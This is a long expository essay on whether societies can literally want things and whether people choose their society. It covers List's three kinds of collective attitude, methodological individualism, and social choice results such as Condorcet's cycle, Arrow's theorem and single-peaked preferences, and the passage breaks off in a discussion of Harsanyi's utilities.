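# Whether Societies Have Desires, and Whether Anyone Can Choose the Society They Live In

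## What it means for a society to want something and for a person to choose a society

Journalists, historians and voters say every day that Norway wants to stay out of the European Union, that a country fears its neighbour, or that a society has decided smoking indoors is wrong. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether such sentences are ever literally true, and about what would make them true. A second dispute is about choice. A society shapes the life of everyone born into it, and it is far from obvious that people choose the society they live in, or that anybody chooses what it becomes. Work on the two disputes is scattered across the philosophy of mind, political theory and social choice theory (the mathematical study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one result). Some of the disagreement comes from people using "society", "want" and "choose" in different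 senses, so those senses need to be distinguished before the arguments can be assessed.

### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence about Norway could mean that most Norwegians would vote against joining. It could also mean that Norwegians share an attitude and know that they share it, the way people in a village all know that everyone wants the rain to stop. Or it could state the policy of the Norwegian state, which diplomats would go on carrying out even if polls went against it for a year. The philosopher Christian List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls these an aggregate, a common and a corporate attitude, and complains that people confuse them in both everyday talk and social science.

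An invented town of 100 adult residents illustrates the differences. Someone has proposed a bypass to carry lorries around the town. In a poll of all the residents, 60 want the road and 40 do not. All 100 want fewer lorries on the High Street, and each knows that the others want this too, because they complain about lorries to each other daily. The council has passed a resolution against the bypass because the money would come out of the school budget, and its officers are planning a weight limit on the old bridge instead. The town wants a bypass if the poll decides what it wants. It does not if wanting requires a shared and openly known wish, because the residents share a wish for fewer lorries, not a wish for the road. It also does not if council policy decides, and the council is acting on that policy.

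An aggregate attitude summarizes individual attitudes according to a rule. The town wants the road under simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule, even though no resident has changed their mind. List cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that produces it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, adds that the attitudes of people outside the majority matter too. He is writing about beliefs, but the point also applies to desires. A town with 60 residents in favour of a bypass and 40 who don't care looks more like a town that wants one than a town with 60 in favour and 40 firmly against. An aggregate attitude also need not have any effect within the group, since the residents might never hear of the poll. Even people who share only a year of birth can have aggregate attitudes,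 and nobody should expect those attitudes to be consistent in the way one person's would be, because no one person holds them.

A common attitude requires much more. On List's definition, every member holds it, every member believes that every other member holds it, every member believes that every other member believes this, and so on. The extra layers matter because people often act only if they expect others to. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, describes five friends who would each like to go out to the bar together. Their aggregate desire is unanimous, but all five stay at home because none of them knows that the others feel the same and nobody makes the first move.

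The upper layers can also exist without the bottom one, as when everybody believes that everybody else wants something that hardly anybody wants. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults grossly overestimated how far other whites supported racial segregation. Such a society may behave as though it had a wish that few of its members have, and it may change quickly once people speak up. List reports the political scientist Gerry Mackie's account of how campaigners ended footbinding in China, in which parents formed associations and publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledges had to be public for neighbours to learn that these parents had changed their minds.

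A corporate attitude belongs to an organised group as an agent in its own right, though some philosophers deny that such agents exist. In the invented town, the council's refusal may be one. It guides what the officers do even if the residents disagree with it or have never heard of it. Pettigrew thinks List ties this category too tightly to agency. He imagines jurors who all think a defendant guilty because of evidence that the judge has ruled out, but who set it aside as instructed and find him not guilty. Pettigrew holds that the jury believes the defendant innocent because the rules for juries lead to that result, even though a jury does too little to count as an agent. His view is plausible for beliefs but harder to apply to desires, because a state that never disposes its holder to do anything hardly counts as a desire.

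None of the three readings requires a town spirit that exists apart from the residents. Philosophers express this point with the term supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger whose copy of an El Greco matches the original molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes, even if it sells for less at auction. Likewise, two towns whose residents matched in every attitude, relation and action could not want different things.

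List's three kinds of collective attitude differ in how much one has to know about the residents. To determine their aggregate attitude to the bypass, one needs only their individual attitudes to it and a rule for combining them. For a common attitude, one also needs their beliefs about each other. For the council's corporate attitude, one may need their views on schools, taxes and bridges, as well as who sat on which committee and what each of them did there. List therefore holds that corporate attitudes depend entirely on individuals but do not reduce in any straightforward way to individual attitudes on the same matter. The main positions differ, among other things, on whether these two claims can be held together.

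### Population, nation and state

A society is a large, lasting population living under shared rules and institutions, whether or not a single body makes decisions for it. In *What is a society?*, the biologist Mark Moffett (2025) defines the term more broadly, as any bounded group that is larger than an immediate family, can last for generations, controls a physical space, and has members who recognise one another as members. His definition includes nations, hunter-gatherer peoples and chimpanzee communities.

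He argues that two more familiar definitions of a society fail. Shared culture can't define a society, because modern societies draw on many cultures. Even China's Han majority combines peoples that were once independent. Cooperation can't define one either, since members of the same society quarrel and separate societies sometimes help each other. That leaves a shared sense of who belongs. A group can have this without any means of making decisions, so it would be a mistake to include a decision-making body in the definition of a society and then conclude that societies make decisions.

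"Norway" can name a population, a nation or a state, and each could have desires in a different sense. The population is the people who live there, and it can have aggregate desires even if its members take no interest in one another. The nation is the people who regard each other as belonging. It might have common desires, but these require every member to meet a condition, which is very demanding in a group of millions. The common attitudes that do hold across a whole country are likely to be mundane, such as the belief that a certain kind of banknote is money, which List points out is what gives the note its value. The state is organised to decide and to act, so it is the natural candidate for corporate desires. It can also have attitudes that would surprise the population, since, as List observes, it may act through its intelligence services on matters most citizens have never thought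 about.

Speakers rarely say which of these they mean. Pettigrew compares two sentences about Russia. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is naturally about Russians in general. The claim that in 1917, as the Brest-Litovsk talks opened, Russia expected milder German demands than it got is about a delegation, perhaps only its chief negotiators. Only a listener who already knows the history can tell the two apart. Others may conclude that a whole people held the opinion of a few diplomats. Pettigrew concludes that people should stop using such sentences, while List asks only that they say which kind of attitude they mean. List's remedy seems sufficient for careful writing if the writer also says which people and, for a summary, which rule, but it will not help much with headlines.

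### Wanting without feeling

Someone could accept all of this and still object that a town doesn't really want a quiet street, because the town itself feels no longing for one. The strength of this objection depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats desire as a disposition to act. On this theory, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get one tea. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes the same approach as identifying desire by its role alongside belief, rather than by any particular feeling. A rival theory holds that pleasure is essential to desire. To want tea is then to be disposed to feel pleased when one seems to have it and displeased when one seems not to. The philosopher Galen Strawson, who defends this theory, imagines creatures that cannot act at all but can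 still feel pleased or displeased, and he thinks they would have desires.

A functional desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about and to adjust its behaviour when circumstances change, whether or not the holder feels it. A felt desire is one that its holder consciously experiences. The council's refusal of the bypass is plausibly a functional desire. If the county proposes a cheaper route, the officers draft a new objection, and if a court strikes down the weight limit, they look for another way to reduce lorry traffic.

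The part about adjustment keeps the idea from applying to everything. The encyclopedia's entry on desire notes that if any disposition to act counted as a desire, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. A town can also do something regularly without wanting it. The High Street jams every Friday at five, but if the lorries stopped coming, nobody would bring in more to keep it jammed.

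Not everyone accepts that a functional desire is a desire. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues on scientific grounds that wanting an outcome means representing it as pleasant, so that pleasure is part of the desire itself, and that many philosophers confuse desires with mere goals. By that standard, the council has only a goal unless something in its workings plays the role of pleasure. But Carruthers also thinks that pleasure can be unconscious, so his view does not imply that every desire is felt. The distinction between functional and felt desire simplifies the literature, but it is useful because evidence that a society pursues something is not evidence that it feels anything.

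The case for taking functional desires seriously in groups usually rests on functionalism, the doctrine that the role a mental state plays, not what it consists of, makes it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately simple account of pain that doesn't mention nerves. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. List applies the same reasoning to organisations and says their desires are whichever arrangements of members and procedures play the role of desires.

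Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is another way to reach a similar conclusion. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, without first looking for the inner states that constitute them. The two approaches can give different answers. Pettigrew describes a university where nobody thinks women's work is worth less than men's, but the pay scales, promotion procedures and working conditions all operate as if somebody did. Ascribing the belief to the university may be the best way to explain what it does, yet a functionalist who looks for the state that constitutes the belief may not find one. Many claims about what "society" wants also predict well enough, though it is hard to say what in the society they describe.

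A thing is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that thing. List deliberately leaves phenomenal consciousness out of his definition of an agent, and whether a society could have it is a separate question from whether a society could want something.

### Three ways of choosing

Choosing a society can mean picking one from among those that exist. People do this when they emigrate, and political theorists call it exit. It can also mean taking part in choosing the rules of the society one already lives in, by voting, arguing or protesting, which they call voice. In the invented town, a resident who hates lorries can sell her house and go, or she can turn up at council meetings. (Changing towns is not changing societies, but the options have the same shape.)

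There is also steering, which means deciding where a whole society goes over generations. Suppose the council gives in and builds the bypass. The shops on the High Street lose their passing trade, a supermarket opens by the new roundabout, commuters buy houses because the drive to the city is now quick, and forty years later the town is a suburb. The fact that somebody decided on each step doesn't mean that anybody decided to turn the town into a suburb.

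The obstacles differ too. Leaving takes money and another society willing to let one in. Having a voice takes a procedure in which one's contribution counts. Steering a society takes some way of making today's decisions hold against what everyone else will do, including people not yet born. A person may therefore be free to leave but have no influence at home, or have a vote that counts but no say over the next century. Moffett starts from the assumption that people do not join societies because they judge it to be in their interest, and that membership is as central to ordinary human life as finding a mate or rearing a child. This assumption concerns how people come to belong to a society, and leaves open what they can do about their membership as adults.

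The phrase "society decided" raises the questions of desire and choice together. If a society has no will of its own, the phrase doesn't identify who chose, and one has to ask which people or processes made the decision. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) allows that a society can act where it has a widely recognised decision procedure whose results are effectively enforced, as when Danish society does not recognise polygamous marriages. In such cases, one can find out what the procedure was and who took part. But "society decided to have smaller families" refers to the choices of millions of couples, influenced by the price of housing and other concerns.

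## The view that only individuals have desires

Individualists about desire hold that only individual people have desires, and that a sentence about what a society wants is at best shorthand for a claim about its members. They can accept that such sentences are useful, and that some are even true. They base their case on how people talk about groups, how social scientists explain what groups do, and what politicians can leave out by talking about "society".

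### Figures of speech and summaries

John Austin, the nineteenth-century legal philosopher, thought that people treat a group as a single subject only by a fiction, which saves them from naming everyone in it. Anthony Quinton wrote in the 1970s that ascribing a desire to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. On his account, someone who says the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most workers are.

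Quinton's translation of claims about a group into claims about its members seems right for many sentences. People who hear that Norway loves skiing take it to mean that Norwegians do. The translation works less well for a body that makes decisions. Suppose a third of the councillors in the invented town want a bypass, a third want a tunnel and a third want to spend nothing. They settle on a weight limit for the old bridge, which was nobody's first choice and which most of them privately expect to fail. The officers then work towards the weight limit. "Most councillors want a weight limit" is a poor translation of "The council wants a weight limit" in this case. Quinton could reply that the councillors want it as a compromise, but then the translation has to include the council's rules and what each faction would put up with, and it no longer summarizes the members' attitudes to weight limits.

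An individualist can drop Quinton's formula and keep Austin's fiction. The literal truth is then a long story about councillors, votes and officers. Philip Pettit argues against treating organised groups as fictions, starting from similar gaps between a group's decisions and its members' views. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Irina Spiegel (2026) offers a recent version of the long story. She objects to reading "Russia is the aggressor" as a literal claim about a collective agent, and argues that individuals synchronize with one another in waging a war.

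Spiegel takes her account of synchronizing from the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello. People who run to the same shelter in a storm each have only their own aim, but early humans who hunted an antelope together each knew that the others shared the aim and which role each had to play. Tomasello hypothesizes that later, about 150,000 years ago, groups grew too large for everyone to coordinate in person, and people came to rely on conventions that everyone in the culture knew. Spiegel thinks a simple scheme covers both stages: a rule such as majority combines individual intentions into a synchronized intention. She sees no need for a further entity that has the intention.

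In this scheme, what a group does depends on how it is organised as well as on what its members want. If six hunters want hares and five want antelope, they hunt hares under majority rule but may hunt antelope if the eldest decides. Spiegel can accept this, since such rules also exist only in what people do and expect. Her account has more trouble with whole societies. She holds that synchronizing requires all the members to share, if only tacitly, the wish to belong to the group. A hunting party could meet this condition, but a country contains infants, unwilling conscripts and people who would leave if another country let them in.

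### Explaining a group through its members

Methodological individualism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* defines it, is the doctrine that social scientists must explain social phenomena by showing how they result from individual actions, and must explain those actions by the beliefs, desires and other mental states that motivate them. The sociologist Max Weber gave the doctrine its classic form in 1922. He thought sociologists should treat states and companies solely as results of what particular people do, because only a person's action is "subjectively understandable". He did not object to people saying that a state has plans or a company suffers losses. Apologising for a cough counts as an action because it has a motive that an observer can grasp, whereas the cough itself is mere behaviour.

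The economist Friedrich Hayek applied this method to prices. In his view, someone who notices that the price of wheat moves with the date of the first frost doesn't understand the connection until they see that frost cuts the harvest and changes how suppliers and consumers compete. He also used the method to explain patterns that nobody intends. For example, each person who takes the easiest route through a wood flattens the undergrowth a little, which makes the route slightly easier for the next person, until eventually a path forms.

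Karl Popper and his student J.W.N. Watkins defended a version that is harder to justify. Popper thought social science looks for causes just as physics does, and he denied that understanding has any special role in it. Critics such as Leon Goldstein and Steven Lukes replied that this removes the methodological reason for preferring explanations in terms of individuals, and leaves only a claim about what the social world consists of. Watkins called these explanations "rock-bottom" and others "half-way", but he conceded that a half-way explanation, such as one linking inflation to unemployment, need not be false or meaningless.

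Jon Elster's criticism of his fellow Marxists in the 1980s probably shows the method at its best. Some of them claimed that capitalists keep a "reserve army of the unemployed" in order to hold wages down. But a capitalist who stops hiring early gives up profit, while rival firms get most of the benefit of lower wages, so each has a reason to go on hiring. Unemployment may benefit capitalists as a class without any of them acting to cause it. Elster complained that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". Anyone who says that society wants something can likewise be asked who would have to do what, and why.

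Individualists can go further and argue that a group's desire is redundant. If an observer knows what every councillor, officer and resident wants and believes, what position each holds and how they are all related to one another, she can work out every vote and every letter. Telling her that the council wants lorries off the High Street doesn't help her predict what happens next.

The usual reply appeals to multiple realisability, the idea that many different arrangements of parts can produce the same property. Suppose a council keeps lorries off the High Street for thirty years. The councillors who start the policy own shops there. Their successors care about children walking to school, and the ones after that mostly want to avoid a row with the residents' association. The officers who draft the objections only want to keep their jobs. By the end, the original councillors have all left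 and nobody on the council shares their motives. Yet the council still objects whenever a haulier applies for a route through the centre, and its officers write a new restriction whenever a court strikes one out.

An explanation based on the shopkeepers' motives would be accurate for the first few years, but anyone who relied on it would expect the policy to lapse when the shopkeepers retired. The all-knowing observer would avoid this mistake by tracking each new councillor. But she would then have thirty separate explanations, one for each year, and would still need to notice that the outcome did not depend on the differences between them. We express this directly when we say that the council is committed to keeping lorries out.

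List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use this kind of case to reconcile the two sides. They agree with individualists that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. They deny that a description of individuals always captures everything that matters for an explanation. In their account an explanation has to refer to the group level when three conditions hold:

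- The system has both a lower and a higher level of description.
- So many different configurations of individuals can produce the higher-level property that one cannot feasibly redescribe it in terms of individuals.
- The causal relation in question holds whichever of those configurations is in place.

One of their examples is the hypothesis that democracies do not fight each other. Political scientists usually explain this by features of democracies that favour compromise, and countless combinations of voters, politicians and officials can produce those features. The conditions also identify cases where the individualist is right. If the town's lorry policy had survived only because one stubborn chairman refused to drop it, the chairman's wishes would explain it, and citing the council's commitment would add little.

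The conditions show that group-level explanations are not always redundant, but they do not show that such explanations cite desires. Hayek's path persists even as the walkers and their errands change, yet nobody concludes that the walkers collectively want a path. Similarly, if criminologists traced the fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s to a smaller share of young men in the population, the motives of particular offenders would hardly matter to the explanation, but it would be odd to say that the population wanted crime to fall. The council's policy is a better candidate for a functional desire, because the council adjusts what it does when something gets in the way.

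### Who wants it and who pays

The political argument is less about whether groups could have desires than about what people do by claiming that they have them. Writing on Econlib in 2025, the economist Pierre Lemieux criticized a remark by the AI researcher Demis Hassabis, who had told the *Financial Times* that the stakes of AI included "where we want to go as a society". Lemieux answered that a society has no brain to choose a destination and no legs to get there. He added that people who say where "we" should go, except perhaps saints, never name a place they don't want to go themselves. One of his readers, Michel Kelly-Gagnon, suggested that instead of saying that "Canada is not interested" in becoming the 51st American state, a writer could give the percentage of Canadians who told a named pollster on a given date that they did not want to become American citizens.

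Margaret Thatcher's remark in a magazine interview that there is no such thing as society was partly about the same problem. She complained that people were "casting their problems on society" and asked who society was. Her answer was "individual men and women" and families, so any government help has to come through people. The online essay *Thatcher’s Axiom* restates this in economic terms, using an island inhabited only by Crusoe, who is keen on fish, and Friday, who is keen on coconuts. The island has ten of each. There is generally no single answer to how many coconuts a fish is worth to the island, because it depends on which man holds what, and it can change when the two trade even though the totals stay the same. The essay concludes that measures to improve "society's" welfare are really redistribution, which leaves somebody worse off.

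That conclusion is too strong because, as one commenter pointed out, some changes are better for everyone. Crusoe and Friday, for example, would both gain from draining a swamp full of mosquitoes. Who loses is still a good question to ask about any policy defended in society's name. Lemieux makes the stronger claim that the preferences of a society's members cannot be combined coherently without ignoring some people's. This claim depends on results such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules.

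Kelly-Gagnon's rewriting improves the original sentence if it was about public opinion, since it shows that some Canadians may disagree. But the sentence could also be about the Canadian government's position, in which case the percentage changes the subject. Percentages can also hide who would be most affected. A report that 60 percent of a town want a bypass doesn't identify the people whose gardens it would border, while "the council opposes the bypass" names a body whose members people can question and vote out.

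Lemieux also worries that talk of society as a living thing encourages authoritarian politics. He quotes an early twentieth-century eugenicist, Leon J. Cole, who warned that prolonging the lives of "defectives" interfered with "the social kidneys". This history is a reason to be careful with such metaphors, but it does not settle whether a council or a state can want something. Weber made a similar distinction when he called it a "tremendous misunderstanding" to think that an individualistic method commits anyone to individualistic values.

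### Why stop at persons?

If a society's desires reduce to those of its members, a member's desires might also reduce to something smaller. A commenter on *Thatcher’s Axiom* proposed treating a human being as a collection of subagents, and another objection was that quarks, not people, are fundamental. The redundancy argument makes this problem worse, because someone with complete knowledge of Friday's neurons could predict his every movement without mentioning that he wants coconuts. Individualists presumably don't want to conclude that Friday has no desires.

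Individualists can use Weber's account of action to explain why social scientists stop at the individual, the level where reasons first appear. Neurons and quarks have no reasons that an observer could understand, but a person such as Friday does. This is a principled place to stop, though explanation sometimes has to go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites data showing that step-parents are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. The anger behind such killings is easy to understand, but almost everyone who looks after children feels it sometimes. The difference may be an involuntary inhibition that parents cannot put into words, so asking for their reasons would not reveal it.

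The philosopher Frederick Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, argues against Weber that social agents can also act in subjectively understandable ways. His argument has some force. A resident who reads in the minutes that the council rejected the bypass to protect the school budget understands why it did so, and can argue with the reason. An individualist will say that she has really understood the councillors. But in the compromise over the weight limit, she could know each councillor's private reason and still need to know the terms on which they settled to understand the council's decision.

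Carol Rovane (2014) takes the comparison between individuals and groups furthest in *Group Agency and Individualism*. An agent has what she calls rational unity when its beliefs and aims fit together well enough for it to deliberate and act from one point of view. Rovane holds that this unity is always a product of "effort and will", in a person as much as in a group, though people tend to assume that humans have it by nature and that groups can at most imitate it. Someone who resolves to save money but keeps buying shoes has to work to reconcile her aims, and she may fail. Human beings can achieve rational unity across a whole life, within part of a life, or among several people who think a problem through together. Rovane concludes that there are no natural persons.

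Suppose the treasurer of a small orchestra argues at meetings for whatever the orchestra needs, but at home regrets the pay cut she proposed. If the orchestra really is an agent, Rovane would count the treasurer's reasoning at the meeting as part of the orchestra's point of view, and the rest of the treasurer's thinking as a point of view smaller than a whole human being's. Rovane therefore rejects List and Pettit's claim that people remain complete agents in their own right however deeply they take part in a group.

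An individualist can reply that somebody has to make the effort. In the orchestra, each player makes it separately, and it stops if the players go home. A person starts with one body, which cannot walk in two directions at once, and usually with experiences that come together in a single stream. This is a good reason to think that people achieve and keep unity more easily than groups do. It does not show that groups never achieve unity, unless having a desire also requires feeling it.

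Rovane's own standard supports the individualist more when the group is a whole society. She does not offer her account as a realistic model of most political decision-making, or of decisions in any very large group, and she thinks the grounds for calling a group an agent weaken the further it falls short of the standard. Her main complaint about voting is that people who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, and will therefore disagree on the next question. This is much more true of millions of Norwegian voters than of a small orchestra.

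## The view that a society's desire is the sum of its members' preferences

Someone who treats "the town wants a bypass" as a summary of what the residents want must say how to combine their preferences. One answer is that a society wants whatever results from applying a fair rule to its members' preferences. The result is a social preference, a ranking of the options for the whole society based on its members' rankings. Majority rule is easy to apply when there are only two options, such as building the bypass or not, but it can run into problems when there are three or more.

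### Condorcet's cycle

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose three voters have to choose between A, B and C. From most to least preferred, the first voter ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

In a vote between A and B, voters 1 and 3 choose A. Between B and C, voters 1 and 2 choose B. Between A and C, voters 2 and 3 choose C. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences are not, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. No option counts as the best, because whichever one the voters adopt, two of the three would rather have another.

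A chair who understands this can make any option win by holding it back until the second vote. If she starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B.

The economist Duncan Black found the cycle independently in the 1940s. He recalled feeling "something akin to physical sickness" when the arithmetic turned out to be correct, according to an essay from the Cato Institute.

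### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, asked whether any rule could do better than majority rule. *Public Choice* (2024), a booklet on the economic study of politics, explains that economists needed an answer because Lionel Robbins had discredited utilitarianism among them in 1932. That left them with Vilfredo Pareto's criterion, which favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, but can't choose between the many situations in which no such change is possible.

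Arrow published his answer in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work for every combination of rankings that people could have.
- Social ordering: the rule must always produce a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
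- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking must put it higher too.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: when the rule ranks two options, the only preferences it may take into account are people's preferences between those two.

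The theorem states that if there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Independence is the hardest condition to grasp, and the Borda count, a method of voting by points, violates it. With four options, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter now moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although each voter still ranks A and B in the same order.

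The Borda count always yields a consistent ranking and has no dictator, but it violates independence. This contradicts a common summary of Arrow's theorem, found in the Cato Institute essay, that social preferences must be either inconsistent or dictatorial. The summary leaves out the independence condition, as does Lemieux's claim that nobody can combine preferences coherently without ignoring some people's.

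Condorcet's three rankings help show why the conditions conflict. A group is decisive for A over B if the social ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive for every pair, so there must be a smallest group that is decisive for at least one pair, say A over B. Suppose this group has more than one member, and call one of them Vera. Suppose also that Vera ranks the options A, B, C, the rest of her group ranks them C, A, B, and everyone outside the group ranks them B, C, A.

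The rule must produce a ranking for this combination of preferences because its domain is unrestricted. Everyone in Vera's group prefers A to B, so the social ranking puts A above B. Only her colleagues in the group prefer C to B. If the social ranking put C above B, they would be decisive for that pair without her, but no group that small is decisive for any pair. So B must rank at least as high as C. Since A ranks above B, it must also rank above C. But Vera is the only person who prefers A to C, and independence guarantees the same result whenever she alone has that preference. She is therefore decisive by herself, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive group has several members.

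A person who is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose Vera is decisive for A over C. She ranks the options A, C, B, and everyone else puts C first. The social ranking puts A above C because Vera does, and C above B because everyone does. It must therefore put A above B, however the others rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs and make her a dictator.

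### Whether a society needs a ranking

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to collective choice. Votes among three people can form a cycle because a different pair wins each vote, which does not mean the three are confused in the way that one person with circular preferences might be. Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter from Buchanan's later book with Gordon Tullock, presumes that only individuals choose and sets social rationality aside.

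Buchanan even welcomed cycles in majority voting because they give the losers a chance of winning later, whereas a stable majority could impose its will on the same minority permanently. Econlib (2013) quotes him asking whether a "guaranteed rotation of outcomes" would not be preferable.

Arrow replied in his second edition that a social ranking matters because it makes the result independent of how people reach it. Without one, the chair's choice of voting order can decide the result. Later researchers found that a slightly weaker condition, under which A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C, is enough to prevent this. But Allan Gibbard proved that if Arrow's other conditions are kept, the only additional rules the weaker condition allows create an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which every member has a veto.

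Buchanan's objection defends democracy against the charge of irrationality, but it does little to help someone who thinks a society wants whatever the rule computes. If a society need not have a ranking, there may be no answer to what it wants. Still, the lack of a coherent ranking doesn't prove that a society wants nothing. Experimenters often find cycles when they ask people to choose between options two at a time, and Kenneth May explained these in 1954 as the result of weighing conflicting criteria. We don't conclude from such cycles that people have no desires. A society with a majority cycle could be compared to an indecisive person.

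William Riker's more radical conclusion, that there is no popular will apart from the voting rule, dates from 1982. Part of his case is that cycles let whoever controls the agenda control the result. The other part doesn't need cycles at all. Suppose the residents of the invented town rank three ways of dealing with lorries as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
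| 40 | weight limit | bypass | tunnel |
| 35 | tunnel | bypass | weight limit |
| 25 | bypass | tunnel | weight limit |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the town wants the weight limit. If the top two options go to a run-off, the tunnel beats the weight limit by 60 votes to 40. If residents vote on each pair of options, the bypass wins, beating the weight limit by 60 to 40 and the tunnel by 65 to 35. The residents' preferences are the same under all three rules. Arguably the bypass has the best claim, since a majority prefers it to each rival, but that argument is about which rule is fair, and the residents' rankings alone don't settle that.

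### How often majorities go in circles

Arrow required a rule to handle every combination of rankings because people often have to choose the rule before they know what everyone prefers. Sometimes they know enough to exclude many combinations. For example, if everyone sharing a pie cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule doesn't need to cover rankings in which someone prefers a smaller slice.

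Black found a restriction of this kind that eliminates cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The town's preferences are single-peaked when the options run from cheapest to most expensive, with the weight limit first, then the bypass, then the tunnel. Black proved that with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences always yields a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. (With an even number, ties can prevent a ranking, but they don't in the town.) If the 100 residents stand in order of how much they want to spend, those in the middle want the bypass.

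The preferences of Condorcet's voters, by contrast, aren't single-peaked on any line, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option can't be anyone's last choice, but in Condorcet's example each option is somebody's last choice. Black's result also doesn't guarantee that different voting rules will agree. The town's residents have single-peaked preferences that produce no cycle, yet the three voting rules still pick three different winners.

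If three voters ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be about 6 percent (12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings), and it grows with more voters or options. Real preferences are not random, and *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites Gerry Mackie and others who argue that cycles are rare in practice, but adds that this view is not generally accepted in the literature. The number of documented cycles is hard to interpret because most elections don't record voters' full rankings.

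Mackie also disputes Arrow's independence condition. When asking whether voters in the 2000 American presidential election preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, it is reasonable to ignore how they would have ranked Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also excludes how they ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and, Mackie argues, was a relevant alternative in any ordinary sense. This argument makes the Borda count look less suspect, although the method remains easy to manipulate. For example, the voter who moved B to the bottom of her list may have been lying to help A.

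List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, gather them for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to competing experts, and then interview them again. The samples ranged from 132 to 343 people. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, List and colleagues found the order of options along a line for which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences.

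That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The average rise was 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and zero on the three most prominent issues. The largest increase, from 52 to 80 percent, was on how towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. Participants came closer to agreeing on what the dispute was about, especially if they ended the weekend better informed, but they did not generally come to agree on the best option. A measure of agreement on first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues.

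Riker foresaw that discussion might have this effect, but expected it only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reasonably answer that an issue can be important without yet having attracted much attention. But people may still find it hard to agree on what is at stake when one judges a road by its cost and another by its effect on children's lungs.

On eight of the thirteen issues in the polls, the option that did best in pairwise majority comparisons was different after the weekend. In one Texas poll, new wind or solar plants led at the start and energy conservation led at the end, as the number of people who put conservation first rose from 25 to 115. Even without cycles, then, anyone who identifies a society's desire with its members' preferences has to decide whether to use the preferences people have or those they would have after thinking about the issue. Since most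 people never attend such a weekend, using the latter would give the society a desire that few of its members share yet.

### Adding up how much people want things

All these voting rules use only rankings, so a resident with a faint preference for a bypass counts as much as one who would lose her garden to it. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

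People can give slightly more information by grading options as good, acceptable or terrible. With an odd number of people, a rule that ranks options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that his framework had left out this possibility. But a closely related impossibility result holds if people use different standards for the grades, so that one resident's "acceptable" is another's "terrible".

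The economist John Harsanyi reached a much stronger result in 1955 by considering choices under risk. He used expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, which measures how much people want something by the gambles they would accept for it. If Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, we can assign a banana a utility of 1 for her and a coconut 0. If she is indifferent between getting an apple for sure and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut, then an apple has a utility of 0.6.

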